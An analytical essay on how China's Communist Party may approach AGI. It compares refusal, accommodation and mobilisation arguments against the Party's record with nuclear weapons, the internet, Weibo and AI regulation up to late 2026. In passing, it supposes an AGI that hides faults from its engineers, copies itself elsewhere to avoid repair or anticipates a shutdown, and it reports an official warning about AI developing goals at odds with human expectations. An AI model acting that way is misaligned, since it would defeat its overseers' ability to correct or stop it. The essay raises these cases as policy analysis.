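The best-known advocate of the view that China will hold back is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI. His argument has three steps:

1. AGI could take power away from the Party.
2. The Party does not build things that threaten its rule.
3. The Party will therefore hold back from AGI.

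In late 2024 Tegmark told CNBC that the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist, "because they want to be in control". He believes that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that whoever builds it first will therefore lose power to it. At a conference in Lisbon that November he predicted that the US and Chinese governments would both impose safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*.

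Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) makes a narrower claim. He wants governments to hold AGI back only while nobody can control it, much as they keep a drug off the market until tests show it is safe. If engineers learned to control AGI, his argument would give the Party no reason to wait. He also writes that an American race for AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to CNBC unless Chinese leaders don't yet see the danger as he does. A government that expected AGI to overthrow it would gain nothing by building AGI first.

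Tegmark's evidence that Chinese leaders can be persuaded is a story he heard from Elon Musk. Musk warned Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence would control China instead of the Party. They reacted strongly, Tegmark said, and within a month China issued its first AI regulations.

The dates don't support the claim that Musk's warning prompted China's rules on generative AI. *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'* (Butts) reports Musk saying that he gave the warning on a visit in May, which MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) dates to 30 May to 1 June. China's internet regulator had already published its draft rules in April. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that the final version, published in July, was softer than the draft. Musk's own account was also more modest than that claim. AFP (2023)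 quoted him as saying that a superintelligence developed in China would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government", and that he thought the officials "took that concern to heart".

Chinese leaders' own statements are better evidence. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, spoke about AI at Davos in January 2025. By Victor Shih's summary to Patel, Ding said that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are, and must develop the brakes at the same time. Shih found this "extremely revealing" and connected it to leaders' fear that someone will use AI to take power from the Party.

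Ding's words were milder. He compared AI to a car on a motorway and said that without control of the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). In Geopolitechs' translation, the remark follows a sentence about balancing development and security. Ding presented brakes as a condition for going fast, and the remark does not mention any threat to the Party. Shih may well be right about what leaders fear, but he is drawing on his wider knowledge of them more than on this remark.

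Shih also expects support rather than refusal. He thinks the leadership will "pour a lot of money in" and help DeepSeek obtain chips. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut its system down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. Asked what would prompt a shutdown, he imagined AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could handle. Such a shutdown works on a website, but it wouldn't affect copies of DeepSeek's models that other people have already downloaded, and it might not stop a system that could anticipate the attempt.

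In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a long article on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) said he had warned that AI could end Communist Party rule. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen described a more specific political danger, writing that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

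Chen fears here that people will misuse AI, not that AI will take power for itself. Political security comes first among his six risks, ahead of cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopolies, damage to social governance, and changes in warfare. None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), the introduction to a French translation of Chen's article, similarly concludes that the Party worries most about its hold on politics.

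Chen also reaches a very different conclusion from Tegmark's. In the article's opening, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic industry and wants to mobilise the whole country's resources for it, with security as "the baseline requirement". He asks for a platform to monitor AI risks and for faster legislation, but also for more research on chips and software.

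Other official writing does mention machines getting out of control. The head of a provincial social science academy listed "system loss of control" among AI's dangers in a December 2026 People's Daily article that the Party journal Qiushi republished on its website. He wanted humans ready to take over from high-risk systems. Xi also said, in his July speech on keeping AI under human control, that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary on the speech said that keeping AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles.

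So officials accept that AI could threaten the Party, at least in the wrong hands. The weaker premise is that the Party does not build things that threaten its rule. The internet is a counterexample, because the Party promoted it even though it gave critics a national audience. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on the Party to limit its AI out of fear for its rule, because people had predicted the same about the internet and been wrong.

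Someone defending Tegmark could reply that the Party accepted only a filtered internet and banned cryptocurrency, which it could not filter. This is a fair point, but it changes the premise to a narrower one, that the Party refuses only those threatening technologies it cannot make safe for itself. Even this version has little support, because the Party could ban cryptocurrency without weakening China's defences, whereas the minister of state security calls AI the main arena of competition between major powers.

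Leaders also have more reason for caution with AGI than they had with the internet, because a mistake might be impossible to correct. In 1994 they could connect a few thousand scientists and add rules later. But having reason for caution does not ensure that they will be cautious, and some past leaders were reckless, Mao above all. With its premise repaired, the refusal argument predicts restraint only if the leaders come to believe that they could not control AGI. Nothing Ding or Chen said suggests that the leaders believe this.

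### Accommodation

The opposite argument also starts from the internet:

1. Foreigners said that the Party could not control the internet, and it did.
2. AGI presents the same kind of problem.
3. The Party will therefore build AGI and manage it.

Schaefer holds roughly this view. She told CNBC that China would "attempt to dominate AGI" while creating rules and technical systems to limit what AGI may do in China.

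Whether the internet precedent applies to AGI depends on whether the state can change a technology after releasing it. Censors must keep revising their filters because people keep finding new ways to mention banned subjects. Engineers can add a site to the Great Firewall's lists at any time, and Sina could erase a Weibo account for everyone at once, but nobody could alter Bitcoin's ledger this way.

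A chatbot resembles Weibo when a company runs it on its own computers, because the company can retrain the model, block certain questions or close the service. South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes an early case in which a Chinese platform withdrew a chatbot after the chatbot said the Chinese dream was to live in America. Publishing a model's weights makes it more like Bitcoin, because users then have their own copies, which the company can't correct. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish model weights.

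Published models are easier to restrain than Bitcoin in one respect, because running a large one for many people takes a data centre full of expensive chips, which officials can find and close. When they closed Bitcoin mines, mining fell a great deal but did not end. Smaller models that run on a laptop would be much harder to find. Chinese users could remove the censorship from such a model and pass it to friends, but most people would probably keep using the apps already on their phones, just as most never looked for a way around the firewall.

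An AGI might also resist being changed. It might hide a fault from its engineers or copy itself elsewhere before they could repair it, which social media software doesn't do. The Party took about eighteen months to subdue Weibo's influential users, and could recover from several clumsy attempts. Late restraint works only if the state can still act after the first serious failure, and we can't tell from the history of microblogs whether it could after a failure involving AGI.

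#### Private conversations with chatbots

One objection to the accommodation argument concerns the control of ideas rather than runaway AI. Chinese censors developed their methods on public posts, where many people see the same words. Chatbot conversations are private and no two are alike, so they might escape censorship.

Chinese AI services handle too much text for people to read it all. Chen writes that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that Chinese services handled over 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, enough to fill several hundred pages. Hardly anyone chats that much in a day, so most of the traffic presumably comes from business software and AI agents doing long tasks. Shih thinks the authorities will want a human to check all AI-generated content, even from a model they consider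 well trained, but at this volume humans could check only what a machine had already flagged.

But Singer and Sheehan doubt that private slips matter much. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer, so an unapproved remark about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a viral post can reach millions. They suggest this may be one reason regulators eased up slightly on AI after 2023. Their argument fits King and colleagues' finding that censors worried most about posts that might bring people together.

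Chatbots are also less private than they appear, and the Party can control them more easily than an ordinary private chat. When two friends talk on WeChat, the censor has to guess what either will say next, whereas a chatbot's company controls one side of the conversation. It can train the model to avoid a subject or report a user who keeps raising it.

Singer and Sheehan's point explains why chatbots won't start protests better than it explains why they won't change opinions. In Chen and Yang's experiment, foreign news changed the opinions of the students who read it, even though it spread little between them. A popular chatbot with a slight tendency to give frank answers could affect far more people, one at a time, without any post going viral. The Party would then lose some control of ideas, though it would still control organisations.

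Agents further weaken the comparison with a private conversation, because they can post and send messages as well as answer questions. Chen's warning about automated rumours is about this kind of use, where an agent that opens a thousand accounts is broadcasting. Censors already police broadcasting, so agents give them more of the same work.

The internet precedent is therefore good evidence that the Party can keep AI products politically acceptable when Chinese companies host them. It provides some evidence that the Party could control published models, and almost none that it could control an AI that resists correction. Tegmark asked about control of the technology, but people who cite the firewall as proof that the Party could manage AGI are usually answering a question about censorship.

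### Mobilisation

Others look to the bomb:

1. A severe outside threat led the Party to pay almost any price for a decisive weapon.
2. American progress towards AGI is a threat of that kind.
3. The Party will therefore launch a national programme to build AGI.

China's leaders have good reason to see a threat. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy came to centre on slowing China's progress by limiting its access to chips. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI is transforming cyberattacks, and calls the resulting danger to China's critical infrastructure serious. Shih says beating the United States in technology is very important to Xi personally. The South China Morning Post article goes further and argues that Beijing must compete "even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control".

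Chinese leaders also use the language of the weapons programme. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should use its "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" to develop AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). But he also said China should put applications first. Installing AI in factories and hospitals is a kind of mobilisation, yet it is very different from an all-out attempt to build AGI, which would be closer to Mao's bomb programme.

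The two projects differ in other ways that matter:

| | Atomic bomb, 1955–64 | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can work | Three countries already had one | Partial: each stronger model shows that one more step is possible |
| Sign of success | An explosion | People disagree about the definition |
| Users | The armed forces | Hundreds of millions use its forerunners |
| Builders | Ministries and military institutes | Mostly private companies |
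| Foreign equipment | A nearly finished Soviet uranium plant | Advanced foreign chips, which American rules restrict |

Mao could keep funding the bomb through failures because he knew that it would work. Xi cannot be as sure about AGI, but American progress gives him some evidence. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese companies what was achievable and that they were behind. If an American laboratory announced an AGI, the uncertainty would disappear, and a Chinese crash programme would become much more likely, though it would start late.

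The Party could safely relax its rules for weapons scientists only while they worked out of public view. That exemption is harder to copy for AI companies, whose models have public users. Companies could get around this by giving researchers an uncensored model inside a guarded laboratory and the public a filtered version. The Party would then be combining exemption with filtering, and the arguments for accommodation and mobilisation could both be right.

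Private ownership also makes it harder for the state to assemble researchers for a single project. In 1956 Nie Rongzhen could transfer thirty specialists to the missile institute because they all worked for the state. An AI researcher works for a company with customers and investors, and may have chosen it over several others. The state can put pressure on the company, and Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang had begun to screen DeepSeek's potential investors and had told headhunters to leave its staff alone. These steps keep researchers where they are rather than bringing China's best together on one project, which might destroy the competition that helped make Chinese AI good.

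Chips are probably the biggest practical obstacle. Chinese workers were able to finish the uranium plant that the Soviets left behind, but an AGI programme would keep needing new chips, because each generation of models tends to use more of them and old ones fall behind. The American restrictions of October 2022 did less damage at first than Chinese companies had feared, since they had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. By mid-2025, however, Singer and Sheehan thought that a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. The restrictions need not discourage mobilisation, because they give the Party a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and central command is well suited to allocating scarce chips. But they make a Chinese programme less likely to succeed as quickly as the one for the bomb.

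Tegmark would object that AGI is not like a bomb. He calls the race to build it a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, a stronger American programme would give them a reason to bargain with Washington or sabotage its work, but not to build their own AGI. The mobilisation argument holds only if they believe they could control what they built, and the refusal argument only if they believe they couldn't.

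### How much can seven cases show?

If we count only the technologies, the Party adopted some version of all four: nuclear weapons, the internet, microblogs and blockchain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a repeat from a few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the trials. This gives (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about an 83 per cent chance that the Party will adopt some version of the next technology.

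That number is worth very little. The rule works only if AGI belongs to the same group as the other four, which Tegmark denies, and if the cases are independent, which they are not, because microblogs ran on the internet and the same officials regulated both. "Some version" also covers outcomes as different as a working hydrogen bomb and a state-run ledger that few people needed.

Historians also chose these cases knowing how they ended. Refusals are probably missing from the record more often than adoptions, because nobody commemorates a technology that leaders briefly considered and dropped. But journalists can bias the selection the other way, because they write more about a dramatic ban than about the many machines the Party imported without hesitation. A fairer sample would start with a list of technologies that looked politically dangerous before anyone knew what the Party would do.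 The list would include satellite internet. According to MIT Technology Review, Musk's Starlink network has long worried Beijing because it can get around communication blackouts.

The leaders also differed. Mao approved the bomb and began the campaigns that nearly wrecked the programme. Deng delegated to scientists, and his successors let the internet and Weibo grow. Under Xi, the party has tightened control through the crackdown on influential Weibo users, the cryptocurrency bans and the limits on AI researchers' travel. A forecaster who gives more weight to Xi's years should therefore expect more control over AGI than the average of the seven cases suggests. But none of those decisions meant giving up something Xi considered essential to competing with the United States, so they don't show what he would sacrifice for control.

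The cases are more useful for deciding what evidence to look for than for estimating probabilities. For instance, if leaders have mostly insisted on keeping control of organisations, then who owns and directs the AI laboratories should be better evidence of their intentions than what a chatbot is allowed to say about Tiananmen.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Each argument implies different decisions about research, staff, release and ownership.

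| | Refusal | Accommodation | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The state caps or forbids work on the most capable systems, even while American laboratories continue | Several companies compete at the frontier, under growing rules on their products | A central body sets one goal and gives its projects first claim on chips and electricity |
| Staff | Leading researchers move to narrower or safer kinds of AI | Researchers choose their employers, subject to vetting and travel limits | The state assigns researchers and eases political demands on them |
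| Release | Companies withhold their most capable models and stop using them internally | Companies release models widely with filters, and regulators restrict them after trouble | The best models stay secret, and the public gets weaker ones |
| Ownership | The state closes laboratories or takes them over to stop their work | Private owners remain, under supervision | The state directs the leading laboratories or merges them |

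Limits on researchers' travel, speeches about safety and censorship of chatbots fit all three arguments, so they can't help us choose between them. The Party would limit travel, for example, whether it wanted to stop AGI, supervise it or win a race for it. Large budgets are evidence that the Party doesn't want to stop AGI, but they fit both an ordinary industrial policy and a crash programme.

Secrecy and state ownership are also ambiguous, because a government might take over a laboratory either to stop its work or to speed it up. The use of chips after a takeover would help to show which. Idle data centres would support refusal, while giving the company chips that other companies had ordered would support mobilisation.

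A new top-level committee for AGI would be another strong sign of mobilisation, especially if it could overrule the ministries on who gets chips. Shih expects AI to stay under the Party's existing cybersecurity leadership, because leaders care most about security. But he told Patel that concentrating chips, land and power stations on one company would cut across several leaders' responsibilities, and could justify a separate group for AGI. Zhou Enlai's special committee had that kind of broad authority over the bomb project.

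Publishing the weights of a leading model is evidence against both refusal and mobilisation. A government that feared the technology would not let anyone download it, and one that saw it as a decisive weapon would not give it to the Americans. If regulators allow such releases for years and then stop them after domestic unrest, the halt would look like the late restraint of Weibo. A halt after a jump in what the models can do would suggest that leaders had begun to fear, or to prize, the technology itself.

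## How the predictions have fared: Chinese AI policy from 2017 to 2026

China published its first national AI plan in 2017, so there are now nine years of decisions to compare with the forecasts. Singer and Sheehan argued in July 2025 that these decisions follow a cycle, in which Chinese leaders loosen controls to help companies grow when they think China is behind in AI, and tighten them again when they feel strong.

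| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Ambitious targets, heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
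| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, a general AI law postponed |
| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Undecided when they wrote |

In the second period, the government stopped the stock market listing of Alipay's parent company Ant, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and ruined most of the private tutoring industry.

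The cycle is plausible, but it rests on only two changes of direction, and some of the dates fit it badly. Singer and Sheehan start the crackdown in early 2020, when the first Covid lockdowns were pushing growth to its lowest in decades. The deepfake rules took effect in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. Until 2025, leaders' confidence in Chinese AI also mostly rose and fell with the economy, so the earlier periods can't show whether that confidence or the economy moved policy. The fourth period is the first real test, because AI companies were doing well in a weak economy.

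The events of late 2022 also bear on the theory of fearful rulers. Protests against Covid restrictions gave leaders a reason to tighten control, while ChatGPT and the American chip restrictions gave them a reason to loosen it. Within months they loosened their plans for AI, which suggests that they gave more weight to the foreign danger, at least for a technology that had played no part in the protests.

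### The rules of 2023

In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard, because every language model makes mistakes. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for changes too.

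The final version, in July, required companies to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, rather than to guarantee it. It also exempted anyone who developed or used generative AI without offering it to the public in China. These rules therefore applied to a company only once it launched a product, and it could train and test models before then without asking permission. The planning commission, whose main concern is economic growth, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence.

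The government had only relaxed a draft, and companies still faced more regulation in August 2023 than a year earlier, when China had no rules specific to chatbots. They had to pass a security assessment and register before a public launch, which took some of them several months, according to ChinaTalk.

### A forecast that censorship would keep Chinese models weak

Some observers expected much worse. An essay posted on an online forum in 2023 argued that China would not reach AGI by building ever larger language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, partly because the Party would not allow it. According to the essay, nobody can guarantee that a language model will never mention a banned subject, so any powerful Chinese model would eventually produce text about Tiananmen. Companies would either keep their models weak or release a strong one and have the government shut it down. The essay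 cited the April draft as evidence.

Neither thing happened. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both the premier and Xi. By March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026). American companies still lead, but in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its weights. The model came fourth among 189 in Artificial Analysis's tests, according to *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026).

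The essay was right that language models sometimes give unacceptable answers to sensitive questions, but it wrongly assumed that regulators would punish every one. Their audits check whether a model answers such questions acceptably at a high rate, and a company can add filters to catch many of the remaining failures. The regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Part of that increase presumably came from more companies applying, but the government would not have approved 302 services in two years if it found the technology intolerable.

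The essay did better on chips. It predicted that American restrictions would hold Chinese developers back, and they have. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the Shanghai AI conference that July. People in the industry said that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips, which they accessed through partners abroad.

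But the essay gave China almost no chance of making its own advanced chips for data centres, and it underestimated what engineers could do with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and relied more on efficiency than on size. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 of its own chips to compensate for their individual weakness. The company Zhipu has trained a version of one of its models on Huawei hardware.

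### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between an invented "Believer" and "Skeptic" over whether China was racing to AGI, and sided with the Skeptic. It found no central AGI project and no effort to concentrate the country's resources on one. The industry ministry had listed AGI as a funding priority, but it had listed the metaverse as well. The projects the ministry described were data centres of just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that money was also meant for robots, new materials and much else.

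That October the Jamestown Foundation argued the opposite, that AGI was already a top priority in state planning. Its best evidence is local. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths" to AGI, and Shanghai began an AGI programme of its own in April 2025. Jamestown also argues that planners want both AGI and everyday applications, because applications bring in money and public support while advanced research secures independence from foreign technology.

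Jamestown's reading of the national AI+ plan of August 2025 is less convincing. The plan aims to put AI into science, industry, public services and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown calls these goals "AGI-linked", but the passages it quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none of them uses the Chinese term for AGI. The plan's main numerical targets are for adoption, with more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets without building anything more capable than the models it had in 2025.

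The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 moved a little towards Jamestown's position. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. The new plan raises the possibility of very large computing clusters and briefly mentions exploring pathways to AGI, which puts the idea in the country's main planning document. The government's work report for the same year, which sets more immediate tasks, does not mention AGI.

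The plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Nie Rongzhen's weapons scientists also had much technical freedom, but they worked for the state on a goal it had set, while AI companies mostly choose their own goals. The arrangement is closer to the early 863 Program, where committees of scientists had the role that companies would have now. Officials later took the decisions back from those committees, and they may eventually do the same with the companies.

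ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and changed their tone. The state has since moved some way in that direction. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, that central and local governments want shares in other start-ups, and that officials are helping allocate the country's most advanced chip-making capacity. A June 2026 article on the website of Qiushi lists the whole-nation system among China's advantages in AI.

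But no public body has the kind of authority over the leading laboratories that Zhou Enlai's committee had over the bomb programme. Nor does the state seem to assign researchers, merge companies or keep the best models secret. ChinaTalk's verdict about a central project therefore still holds. Jamestown is right that the state pays for some AGI research and would like it to succeed, but wrong to treat it as the centre of policy.

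### Where control has tightened since 2025

The Party has tightened several kinds of political control over AI since DeepSeek's success.

| Measure | What it restricts | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules, in force from September 2025 | AI-generated content without a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file | Public information |
| Block on the sale of Manus, April 2026 | Foreign ownership of an AI company | Organisations and money |
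| Travel approval for AI staff, reported in May 2026 | Movement abroad | People |
| Draft export rules, October 2026 | Transfer of AI technology abroad | Organisations and money |

Registration before launch also continues, and belongs with labelling as a control of public information.

The Manus decision shows how far the Party will now go to prevent foreign ownership of a company. Manus makes an AI agent that can write an app or prepare a budget with little supervision. It began in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that by the end of the year it had annual revenue of about $100 million, growing by a fifth each month. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company, and began putting Manus's technology into its own products. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) puts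 the price at about $2 billion.

The planning commission opened a security review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January, citing the transfer of data and foreign ownership of services operating in China. On 27 April it banned the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw, ABC News reports in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in Chinese AI under security rules dating from 2021.

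For two decades the Party had tolerated legal structures that let foreigners fund Chinese internet companies from offshore. But it objected to Meta's offer for Manus, even though the company had already moved its headquarters out of China. It did not object to the technology. Graylin and colleagues cite a report that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, which would keep the agent in use under a Chinese company's control.

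The draft export rules have a similar purpose. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) in July about limiting foreign access to their best models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may fund AI start-ups, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference that month said that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the companies hadn't yet heard, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restriction was narrower than reported.

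The draft of 16 October supports the last of these. It covers 23 AI technologies but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It does not cover papers and models that are already public, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The outright bans include the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Much depends on how officials apply the licences. If a company needs one before it publishes a new model's weights, the state gains a veto over releases that it has mostly left to companies. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the final rules have not been issued.

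### Does the cycle still fit?

Singer and Sheehan expected the Chinese state to tighten control again as it grew more confident, and since mid-2025 it partly has. They had already noticed officials screening DeepSeek's investors and limiting its staff's travel, and the state has since extended both practices to other companies.

The motive fits less well, because some of the new measures seem to come from worry about foreign strength. The Straits Times reports that concern about American models such as Mythos had made China keener to protect its own. The theory of fearful rulers doesn't clearly predict this either, because it barely covers what leaders let out of the country.

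Within China, the government has kept encouraging people to use AI. The Five-Year Plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new industry grow and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. Delayed restraint looked improvised in the case of Weibo, but the plan makes it official policy. Angela Zhang, a law professor who discusses the plan for DigiChina, says China has taken a similar approach to generative AI.

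So the state has been tightening controls at the border while promoting AI at home, and a cycle that runs from loose to tight can't easily describe both. The economic half of the theory remains hard to judge, because recent growth falls between the boom of 2021 and the slump of 2022. Growth was 4.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by technology exports, according to a headline in China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026).

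### Has the Party limited research itself?

No published rule caps the size or ability of a model that a Chinese company may train. The measures since 2023 apply when a company launches a product, sells itself, sends technology abroad or lets its staff travel. They can still slow research indirectly. For example, a founder who can't sell to a foreign buyer may find it harder to raise money. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders.

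Leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AI that improves itself, which many safety researchers consider the most dangerous kind of progress. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collects remarks by several of them in *Trump on superintelligence*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Executives would presumably be more discreet if the state had told them to stop pursuing it. A secret limit is possible, especially at DeepSeek now that the state is a part owner, but nobody has reported one.

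Under the refusal argument, the state would cap or forbid the most advanced work even while American laboratories continued. By December 2026 there was no public sign that it had done so.

### Shortages and doubts that look like restraint

If a Chinese lab trains a smaller model than an American lab does, an outsider can't tell from the model alone whether the Party held the Chinese lab back. The lab may have lacked chips or money, or its managers may have thought a larger model was a poor investment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and government priorities.

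The chip shortage is the easiest constraint to identify because companies work hard to get around it, which they would not need to do if they were under orders to stay small.

Money was scarce too. In the first quarter of 2025, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier. Alibaba's $52 billion investment plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Politics was one cause. Singer and Sheehan say regulatory scrutiny made investors wary, along with slow growth and tension with the United States. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, have since gone public, so a shortage of money probably explains less in 2026 than it did in 2025.

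Doubt about AGI is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small and underused data centres. Someone who expected AGI soon would have tried to concentrate the chips. By 2026 the companies sounded more convinced, but according to Graylin and colleagues, they mostly used "AGI" to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. The June article on Qiushi's website describes AI as a tool of production without a will of its own. Leaders who think of AGI this way have little reason either to reject it out of fear or to stake the country's future on reaching it first.

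Concern about jobs may be another reason for caution. Chen finds the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" and connects this with the risk to employment, particularly for science and engineering graduates. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that officials also worry about how people will react to the prospect of losing work. This fear is political, but it concerns unrest caused by using AI, so it should slow adoption more than research. It is also hard to reconcile with a plan to put AI agents almost everywhere by 2030.

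A shortage of chips probably explains most of the gap between the best Chinese and American models, and doubt about AGI helps to explain why China has no crash programme. Political control is a much better explanation for the limits on who may own the companies, what their products may show the public and where their staff may go.

### The call for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026 several leaders of American AI companies said that safety might require slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slowing down. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

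Chinese officials had reason to reject Amodei's proposal whatever they thought of AGI, because he had also asked for tighter chip restrictions on China so that America could slow down without losing its lead over the Party. Their response therefore counts less against the refusal argument than it first appears to, even though a government afraid of AGI might have welcomed a proposal to slow down from the country in the lead. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that the official attacks mostly concerned what Amodei wrote about China in his essay and barely addressed the idea of slowing down. Outside government, Chinese technology and policy people doubted Amodei's motives and whether a slowdown could work, but few dismissed it outright. In private, some influential policy advisers expressed growing concern about the risks and an interest in slowing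 down as one response.

In mid-November, a Qiushi article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. jacquesthibs adds that the article didn't call for slower development. A few days later, Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little detail. On 27 November, another commentary on Qiushi's website called for reasonable room for industry to experiment and for safety limits that nobody may cross, but it didn't name any limits.
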